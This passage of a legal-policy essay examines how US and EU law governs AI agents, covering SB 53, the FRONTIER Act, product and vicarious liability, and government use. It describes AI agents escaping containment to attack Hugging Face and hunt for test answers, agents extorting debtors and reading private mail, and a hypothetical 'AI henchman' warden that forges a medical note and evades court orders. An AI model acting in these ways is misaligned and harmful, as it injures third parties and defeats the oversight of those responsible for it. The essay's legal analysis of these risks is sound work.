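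New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes the same approach as SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the New York law has a shorter reporting deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations, and a requirement that large developers keep a current ownership filing with the state. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* reported that June that Governor JB Pritzker was expected to sign it soon. Of the three, only the Illinois bill requires outside audits.

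### Crimes without a human criminal

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", and part of its definition of that term borrows from criminal law. One clause covers a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Theft includes theft by false pretense, so some fraud counts.

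The wording lets a court apply the criminal code's definitions to what software does without deciding whether software can commit a crime. But extortion and theft both require intent, so a court would still have to decide what the hypothetical human intended, and the statute gives no guidance on how to do that.

The clause lists only a few crimes. It doesn't cover an agent that bribes an official, evades tax, trades on inside information or launders money, unless a prosecutor can describe the conduct as theft. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a much wider clause. It covered conduct that would be any crime in California's Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

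The harm threshold narrows SB 53 far more. The law covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A model that murdered exactly 50 people in one incident, with no other injuries, would not meet the casualty threshold. The definition sets out which risks a developer must assess and write about, but it does not make the listed crimes unlawful for an AI agent.

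California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI shows how high the threshold is. The suit concerns a cyberattack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, when they should have been contained in the company's research environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

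An unsupervised cyberattack is the sort of conduct that SB 53 lists, but it counts as harm from a catastrophic risk only if it causes deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, and the complaint's introduction mentions none of these. Loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only other provision that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and it requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. So it is quite possible that hundreds of agents attacked another company without triggering a duty to report under SB 53. The EU's code, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, with no minimum number of victims or dollar losses. The complaint's caption relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and contain no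 provisions on AI.

### Congress and preemption

Congress could preempt these state laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them, which would leave the largest AI developers with one set of rules instead of several. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House released a policy framework on the subject in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would bar states from regulating AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would let them keep general laws on fraud and consumer protection.

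Later proposals have combined preemption with federal duties. A summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn describes a bill that would require safety protocols and transparency reports from large frontier developers while overriding state laws on catastrophic risk. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said it should not pass as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

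Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, all of which must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. It must publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, to judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate. Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day could hurt developers financially, which California's penalty does not.

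The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, and the summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. It would leave in place general laws and state rules on how people use and deploy AI, so a state could still prosecute the firm in the invoice case for extortion. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft at least protected employees and contractors from retaliation.

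Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of the bills would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act would change little for law-following AI. Like California's law, it defines catastrophic risk to include unsupervised AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with the same threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If the Act passed, California's narrow clause would apply nationally, and states could no longer write a broader version into their own disclosure laws.

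### Licensing and approval before release

Under the EU, Californian and New York rules, a company decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to release. A licensing system would give that decision to a public authority, as happens with new medicines.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues including O'Keefe, is the best-known case for considering such rules. It argues that frontier models pose an unusual problem for regulators because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and copies spread easily. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and powers to enforce compliance, which might include licences to deploy or even develop a frontier model. It treats licensing as an option that needs care, and warns that regulation could slow innovation or serve the interests of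 established firms.

California's SB 1047 would have moved toward licensing, but without requiring an official to approve each model before release. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut the model down, a written safety protocol and a yearly outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could have sued those who broke the rules. The state Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

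A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In June 2026 the White House chose a voluntary version, in which some developers share models with the government before release so that it can check them for security risks. The proposed FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than models, but would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

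Opponents say that requiring approval before release would slow useful products and that officials don't yet have reliable tests to base decisions on. The second objection has some force, given how long the EU has waited for technical standards on much simpler questions. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments. Licensing would be hardest on developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because they cannot recall copies or guarantee how others will use them.

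High spending thresholds keep the burden of these rules off small companies. A startup with twenty employees will not spend $10 billion on AI development, and a company that does can afford an auditor. But high thresholds don't limit the power that licensing gives the state. An official who can refuse a licence can also demand favours in return for one. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by setting short time limits and requiring the Secretary to justify an order at a hearing and then, if the developer appeals, in court. An open-ended licensing power would need similar limits.

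Stricter procedure would not by itself produce agents that obey the law, because that depends on what the authority checks. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a debt-collection agent that occasionally commits crimes could easily pass it.

### The invoice case under these rules

In this version of the example, the firm is in California and its agent runs on a model from a large frontier developer. SB 53 puts no duties on the firm, or on a debt-collection service that hired out the agent but trains no frontier models. If the model had been trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, no one in the example would have duties under SB 53, even though such a model could also write a threatening email.

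The agent's conduct fits the definition, because nobody at the firm supervised it and a human who made the same threat would have committed extortion. But the harm is far below the threshold. Even if the full $40,000 counts as a loss, it would take more than 25,000 such invoices to pass $1 billion. The developer therefore has no incident to report and had no reason under SB 53 to consider the possibility of such a threat.

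If agents built on the same model extorted this much from each of 30,000 debtors, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but they probably couldn't be added together because each threat would be a separate incident. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the June draft of the federal bill left out the words "single incident". That draft might have covered a model whose agents committed many small crimes, but the FRONTIER Act put the words back.

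The case fits the definition less well in the variant where the firm orders the threat. A developer could argue that a human who chose the crime and told the agent how to commit it was exercising meaningful supervision, though the Attorney General could reply that giving an order and then leaving the agent unmonitored is not supervision. The agent also has not escaped anyone's control, since it did as it was told. These rules address models that act on their own or help to build weapons, and an agent that commits an ordinary crime on orders does neither.

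Publishing a safety framework would not change what the agent does. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer can fully comply with its framework while its model opens other people's mailboxes. A developer could voluntarily add a promise that its models refuse to commit crimes, but its lawyers would probably advise against it. If the framework included that promise, the Attorney General might argue that the extortion breached it, and the developer would reply that a $40,000 threat has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

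European rules help the debtor somewhat more. If the provider has signed the code, it should have considered lawlessness as a source of systemic risk before release. It must also report serious incidents that its model led to, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Reading somebody's private letters would probably count, because data protection law protects such a right. The provider would have fifteen days to report after learning of its model's involvement. The debtor could be the one who informs it, since the code requires the provider to tell outsiders about its channels for reporting incidents. The provider must then investigate the cause and tell the authorities what, "if anything", it intends to do.

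## Liability after an agent causes harm

A public authority may learn of a serious incident under the rules for frontier developers, but those rules do not provide compensation for the debtor in the invoice case. He must seek it through tort law, the part of private law that lets people sue those who have wronged them. Some scholars expect tort law to deter wrongs as well as compensate for them. If they are right, legislators may not need special rules to make agents obey the law.

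A claimant can sue on four main grounds. Negligence requires carelessness by the defendant, and product liability requires a defective product. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone acting for the defendant. Under a strict liability statute, the claimant only has to show that the defendant's activity caused harm of the kind the statute describes.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

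Suppose the debtor sues the firm, which gave the agent an email account and a browser, set no limits on how it could recover the money, and never read its log. That sounds careless, but a jury would probably want to know what other firms do. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) describes research in which jurors gave much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. If hardly any firms read their agents' logs, a jury may well excuse one that didn't. If the debtor sues the provider instead, he would have to show what it did wrong in training or testing the agent, and the provider holds nearly all the evidence.

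Scholars have proposed standards of care for AI. Under one that the workshop discussed, an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the average for humans and AI systems combined in the same activity. For example, if human and AI debt collectors together commit extortion in one case in 5,000, an agent that does so in one in 1,000 fails the standard. This standard suits accidents, where some rate of harm is unavoidable, better than crimes, because an agent could commit extortion fairly often and still pass if human debt collectors often did the same. Another proposal considers the agent and its developer together, and demands less care from the developer the more reasonably the agent behaved.

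The debtor's losses are also hard to recover in negligence. The debtor lost money and privacy, and probably suffered some distress. Negligence law developed around physical injury and property damage, and English and American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, or distress on its own. Other torts protect privacy, but they usually require an intentional act, and in the original case the firm did not intend one.

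### Defective products

Under product liability, the manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The debtor must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

American courts have not agreed on whether software counts as a product. The question may come up in Florida, whose attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. The claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

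The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law first, and at least one is late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company by itself, so an Austrian claimant would need that national statute.

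Under the directive, the debtor can sue the company that developed the agent or sold it under its own brand. If a defective model made the agent defective, he can also sue the model's developer as the maker of a component. A firm that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer too. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable as well, which gives the debtor someone to sue when European courts cannot easily reach the principal or provider. None of these parties can exclude this liability by contract.

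It also makes the debtor's case easier to prove. Once he has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the debtor shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, but a provider would struggle to prove this about blackmail now that Anthropic has published its experiment.

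A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. An invoicing agent that breaks into a mailbox without being told to is very likely defective.

In the variant, where the firm orders the threat, the provider will blame the firm. But under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The result depends on whether people are entitled to expect an agent to refuse such an order. If a court decided that they are, refusing some illegal orders would become part of product safety without new legislation. This is the closest existing liability law comes to requiring law-following AI, and no court has had the chance to rule on it.

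The directive compensates only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. Only natural persons have a right to compensation. A debtor who hands over $40,000 under threat has suffered none of these kinds of damage. If the threat left him with a diagnosable anxiety disorder, he could claim for that and for losses that follow from it, such as missed work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that businesses that sell agents must pay for harm to people regardless of fault, but not for lost money. It adds that the bank JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear its AI agent's losses.

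### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered losses like the debtor's. Claims would still have required fault, but they would have been easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could in some circumstances have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The directive would have covered financial loss wherever national law compensates it, and companies could also have brought claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

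Pressure to revive the EU's withdrawn AI liability proposal grew after agents from AI companies got into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members of the European Parliament thought the law did not fully protect people or businesses when large AI companies run harmful experiments. Parliament debated the issue in Strasbourg on 22 October. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

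Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is a poor answer to a demand for compensation, though a reasonable one to a demand for more safety rules, because fines under the Act go to public budgets and its high-risk rules do not cover the debt-collection agent. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission nevertheless defended the withdrawal of the proposal, which remains withdrawn.

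### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

If a human employee had extorted the money, the debtor could sue the firm under *respondeat superior*, the form of vicarious liability that applies to employers. He would have to prove that the employee committed a tort within the scope of the job, but not that the firm was careless. Threatening a debtor could well fall within that scope, because the employee was trying to collect the firm's money, as the firm had asked.

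This looks like a natural rule for AI agents. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought a version of it, or the related law of corporate liability, could give private firms adequate incentives.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. An AI agent is software and owes no legal duties, so strictly speaking it commits no wrong for which the firm using it could be liable. The firm could admit everything its agent did and still argue that the agent did nothing unlawful. A court might avoid this absurd result by treating the agent's acts as the firm's own, or by asking whether a human who did the same would have committed a tort. But the person harmed would be relying on the court to extend the doctrine.

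In a 2022 series of online posts making an early case for law-following AI, O'Keefe argued against relying on vicarious liability. The series treats lawlessness as the default for a superintelligent system that does only what its principal intends. Human employees face prison, dismissal and shame themselves, in addition to their employer's vicarious liability. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an AI agent lacks many of these reasons to obey the law, so deterring violations depends far more on the principal's liability.

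### Strict liability and the autonomy defence

Legislators can solve the puzzle by writing the comparison with a human into a statute. Rhode Island's 2025 bill H 5224 would make the developer of a covered AI model strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using it, if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had an adult human done it. The claimant would need to prove the conduct, the injury and the causal link, but not that the developer was careless. The bill is aimed at conduct that the user neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen. It would therefore help in the original invoice case but not in the variant, where the debtor could sue the firm for its own deliberate wrong. The legislature did not pass the bill in its 2025 session.

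California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new claim and leaves other defences alone, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

Air Canada has tried something like the argument that AB 316 forbids. Its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found the airline liable. Under AB 316, a California court would also have to reject the argument, so the firm in the invoice case could not defend itself by saying that the software did it. The firm could still say that nobody in its position would have foreseen the break-in, and the debtor would still need a tort that covers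 his kind of loss.

### The case for relying on liability

These gaps look less serious to scholars who think courts can adapt existing law, with agency law as one guide. Kolt uses agency law to sort the problems that arise when one party acts for another: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, may serve other interests, and may hand work to further agents. Courts have long dealt with all of these problems among humans, but Kolt does not think the old remedies are enough. He lists liability as one of three principles for governing AI agents, along with inclusivity and visibility, and argues that all three need new technical and legal infrastructure.

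Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They use agency law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering, and do not want courts to treat software as a human agent. Their approach relies largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The company that runs an API decides which requests to accept, so a pizza chain could reject an agent's order for a thousand pizzas. The approach also relies on training models to respect human values. Desai and Riedl want developers to train for loyalty to the principal as well, and want agents to explain their actions so that users can reverse mistakes. They conclude that existing technical and legal controls can meet society's demands if such training continually improves.

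APIs do constrain agents, which the more alarming scenarios tend to leave out. But they do little for the debtor, because a mail server accepts the correct password from anybody. Loyalty may even hurt him, since the agent owes it to the firm, and in the variant a perfectly loyal agent sends the threat. One could reply that a fiduciary, someone legally required to act loyally for another, must also obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues report that scholars sometimes understand fiduciary duties this way. But then the duty to obey the law, rather than loyalty, protects the debtor.

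In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should hold them, and the people and companies that use them, to objective standards of conduct. Tort law already does this when it asks how a reasonable person would have behaved. They also argue that a principal should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. In the invoice case, a court would then ask whether a human collector who sent that email would have acted wrongfully, and would hold the firm liable if so. This approach handles the lack of a human wrongdoer well, but it leaves open whether the prospect of paying damages would have prevented the threat.

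### When breaking the law pays

Consider an agent that treats the law purely as a cost to its principal. It breaks the law when

G > p × min(D, A)

where G is the gain from the violation, p is the chance that a court holds the principal liable, D is the damages and A is the principal's assets. The formula uses the smaller of D and A because a firm cannot pay more than it has.

In the variant of the invoice case, the firm stands to gain $40,000 from the threat. Suppose it has $100,000 in assets and faces a 10 percent chance that a court will award $500,000 against it. The firm can lose only its assets, so its expected cost is 0.1 × $100,000, or $10,000, and it still expects to profit from the threat. Changing one or two of these figures can give quite different results.

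| Case | p | D | A | Expected cost | Does a $40,000 violation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 10% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Small firm, damages ten times higher | 10% | $5,000,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Small firm, liability more likely | 50% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Larger firm | 10% | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Large firm, liability very unlikely | 1% | $500,000 | $10,000,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

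Raising damages does not further deter a firm that already cannot pay the full amount. The small firm is deterred only if its chance of being held liable exceeds 40 percent, compared with 8 percent for a firm that can pay in full. A court could deter the large firm in the last row by setting damages above $4 million, which is one argument for punitive damages when wrongs are hard to detect.

The formula is crude. The gain should be how much more the firm gets from the crime than from the best lawful alternative. If the small firm could sue for the debt and expect to keep $32,000 after costs, the threat gains it only $8,000 and is no longer profitable. The firm's managers may also fear prison or a ruined reputation, neither of which depends on the firm's assets. Both points make liability look better than it does in the first row. But for a government agency, official immunity can push p close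 to zero.

Scale can also make liability a stronger deterrent. If the firm's agent threatens 100 debtors, each with an independent 10 percent chance of winning a case, the chance that none of them wins is about 0.003 percent. If the first successful case exposes the agent's logs, and the logs reveal the other 99 threats, the firm almost certainly loses everything, including the $4 million it collected. But this deters the owners only if they haven't already paid the money out to themselves.

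In the original case, nobody makes this calculation about the threat, because the firm doesn't know the agent will send one. Liability has to influence the firm earlier, when it chooses an agent. If a cheap agent commits extortion over one invoice in 1,000, the small firm's expected liability, using the same figures as before, is $10 per invoice, so it will pay up to $10 more per invoice for an agent that never does this. If $500,000 is a fair measure of the harm, the expected harm to debtors is $500 per invoice. The firm's incentive to choose the safer agent is therefore about a fiftieth of what it should be.

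### Detection, proof and insurance

A firm is held liable only if somebody notices the wrong, traces it to the firm, proves that the firm's agent caused the loss, and wins the case. If each of these four steps succeeds 60 percent of the time, the firm is held liable about 13 percent of the time.

Extortion is a favourable case for a claimant because the victim has to know about the threat. If the agent only read the debtor's mail to learn which other creditors he was paying, the debtor might never find out. Causation is harder to prove when the firm has combined agents from several companies, since each provider can blame the others. In Europe, the new rules on disclosure and presumptions should considerably improve a claimant's odds of winning, but only for the kinds of damage that the Product Liability Directive covers.

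Insurance can cover damages that exceed the firm's assets. If the small firm has a policy that covers $500,000, a debtor who wins a claim gets paid in full. But insurance also weakens the firm's incentive to prevent threats. With a deductible of $10,000, its expected cost from a threat falls from $10,000 to $1,000, plus any later rise in premiums. The insurer now bears most of the risk, so it must deter the firm from causing harm. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that this works only if insurers can price AI risks accurately or reduce them, for instance by advising customers on precautions.

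In cybersecurity, a field with similar problems, insurance seems not to have improved customers' security practices effectively. Insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, but it is too early to know whether they will collect good enough data to reward careful customers. An insurer that knew how often each agent on the market commits crimes could set premiums accordingly. Without that data, a firm with a reckless agent may well pay much the same premium as a firm with a careful one. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the customer, so in the variant the debtor would probably be limited to the firm's $100,000.

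### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real test of these doctrines. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet.

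Europe's Product Liability Directive would offer Hugging Face very little, even if the attack had happened after it took effect. Hugging Face is a company, so it has no claim of its own. The models were also still being tested, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Van Sparrentak wants to close this gap. Vicarious liability is hard to apply because it requires a wrongdoer other than the defendant, and there is none here. Negligence fits better because it is meant to cover conduct such as running an experiment without adequate containment, although Hugging Face would have to prove its losses.

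California's suit of 16 November relies instead on the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, removed protections from models during testing, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It rejects the description of the agents as rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This position fits well with AB 316, which bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense but allows argument over whether the harm was foreseeable.

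OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

The penalties are hard to estimate because they depend on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If each of the 700 agents counted as one violation, the total would be $3.5 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any related profits. The injunction may be the most important remedy,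 because a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would apply before the next incident.

OpenAI can pay a large judgment, so limited assets matter less here than the chance of detection. OpenAI says it learned of this attack from the victim. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, a person harmed in one of the undisclosed incidents might not have known whom to sue. The Attorney General had subpoenas and still complains of receiving little beyond published material and redacted messages. A debtor with a $40,000 grievance would have far fewer means of getting evidence.

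## Agents that act for governments

In the invoice case, the creditor is a private firm, which a court can order to pay damages. Suppose instead that the debtor owes the $40,000 to a state tax office, whose agent breaks into his mailbox and threatens him. He may be unable to sue the office at all, because sovereign immunity bars most suits for damages against a government that has not consented to them, and American states retain much of this immunity.

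### What restrains an official

American law partly makes up for this by holding the official personally liable. An official who wilfully deprives somebody of a constitutional right commits a federal crime. The victim of a state official can also sue for damages under 42 U.S.C. § 1983, which covers any "person" who violates federal rights while acting under state authority. The Supreme Court has drastically limited similar suits against federal officials.

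Damages deter officials less than this suggests. Qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. When they do lose, their employer usually pays. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research that found that governments almost always indemnify police officers. In the proceedings of the 2025 workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues add that presidents can pardon criminal abuses and that governments can outspend the people who sue them.

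Legislators therefore rely heavily on restraints that work in advance. Officials swear an oath, and a supervisor can dismiss them. Convicted felons generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear.

None of this threatens an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever doing so serves the principal. When the principal is an official with immunity, such an agent has little reason to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of AI tax agents that choose whom to audit by political affiliation and leave no record of it. A taxpayer would then have nothing to base a First Amendment claim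 on.

### The AI warden

O'Keefe and colleagues' clearest example is set in a state prison. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner is disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of them and forges a note in which the prison physician tells the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return their call until the next day, and by then the damage is permanent.

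If the warden is human, the prisoner has a strong case. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Eighth Amendment forbids deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs, including intentional interference with prescribed treatment. The right is clearly established, so the warden probably has no qualified immunity. The state is immune from suit, but it will probably pay any damages the warden owes.

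Now an AI agent runs the prison by sending orders to the staff, and it forges the same note.

| Possible source of compensation | Human warden | AI warden |
|---|---|---|
| The warden | Liable under § 1983 | Not a "person" under § 1983 |
| The state, directly | Immune | Immune |
| The state, by indemnifying the warden | Usually pays | Has no liability to indemnify |
| The medical staff | Not liable, because the note deceived them | Not liable, for the same reason |

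O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the prisoner has no way to obtain redress. They assume the state has very strong immunity, as Alabama does, and they don't consider the official who put the agent in charge or the company that supplied it.

The official would be hard to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that officials are liable only for their own misconduct, so § 1983 has no equivalent of an employer's vicarious liability. Under *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the prisoner must also show that the official knew of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregarded it. A prisons commissioner who had no reason to expect forged notes would not be liable. She probably would be if she had left the agent running after reading in its log that it withheld another prisoner's medicine last month. This gives commissioners a reason to avoid reading logs, although a court can infer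 that an official knew of a risk if she deliberately avoided learning about it.

The prisoner would have a better chance suing the vendor. Lost eyesight is a physical injury, which ordinary tort law compensates much more readily than a debtor's lost money, and a state's immunity does not automatically protect its contractors. The prisoner could argue that the company was careless or that the agent was defective. A § 1983 claim would be harder. A company whose software runs a prison might count as acting for the state, since the Supreme Court held in *West v. Atkins* (1988) that a private doctor working in a prison under contract did. But most federal appeals courts hold companies liable under § 1983 only for their own policies or customs, and the vendor almost certainly has no policy of forging doctors' notes.

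An injunction avoids the immunity problem, because federal courts can order state officials to stop violating the Constitution even when the state owes no damages. It would come too late for this prisoner but might protect the next one. However, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent without built-in respect for court orders will still defy one if it can do so without exposing its principal to punishment for contempt. The commissioner could comply by switching the agent off, but only if she knew it was disobeying.

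So the prisoner has a reasonable tort claim against the vendor, and a legislature could close most of the remaining gap by making the state pay for harm its agents cause. The debate about the example would then be about prevention, since money can't restore the prisoner's sight.

### Rules for agencies that use AI

The main federal rules on government AI apply in advance. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued one memorandum on using AI (M-25-21) and another on buying it (M-25-22).

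M-25-21 focuses on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and arrange suitable human oversight. It must also give people harmed by a decision a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. M-25-22 covers contracts, including who owns the data and how an agency can change suppliers.

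An AI warden in a federal prison would clearly be high-impact. Testing might well reveal a tendency to forge notes if the agency checked for it, but neither memorandum requires an agency to find out whether its agent would refuse an illegal order. The memoranda also don't bind state prisons, and M-25-21 excludes AI in national security systems. A president who wanted obedient agents could withdraw both memoranda, because they are instructions within the executive branch.

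Procurement rules can govern more of a model's behaviour. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and OMB issued guidance on this in December 2025. If the government can make ideological neutrality a condition of purchase, it could also require that models refuse to commit crimes. That requirement would arguably be easier to define, because legislatures and courts have already defined crimes.

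The EU's AI Act covers prisons and police forces. A system that decides who may receive public health care is high-risk under Annex III, and an agent that can stop a prisoner's treatment may be too. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a contractor runs them. If an army passes its agent to the police, the Act applies. A recital explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI.

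### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Contracts between governments and AI companies matter more where such rules are missing. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over such a contract in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts.

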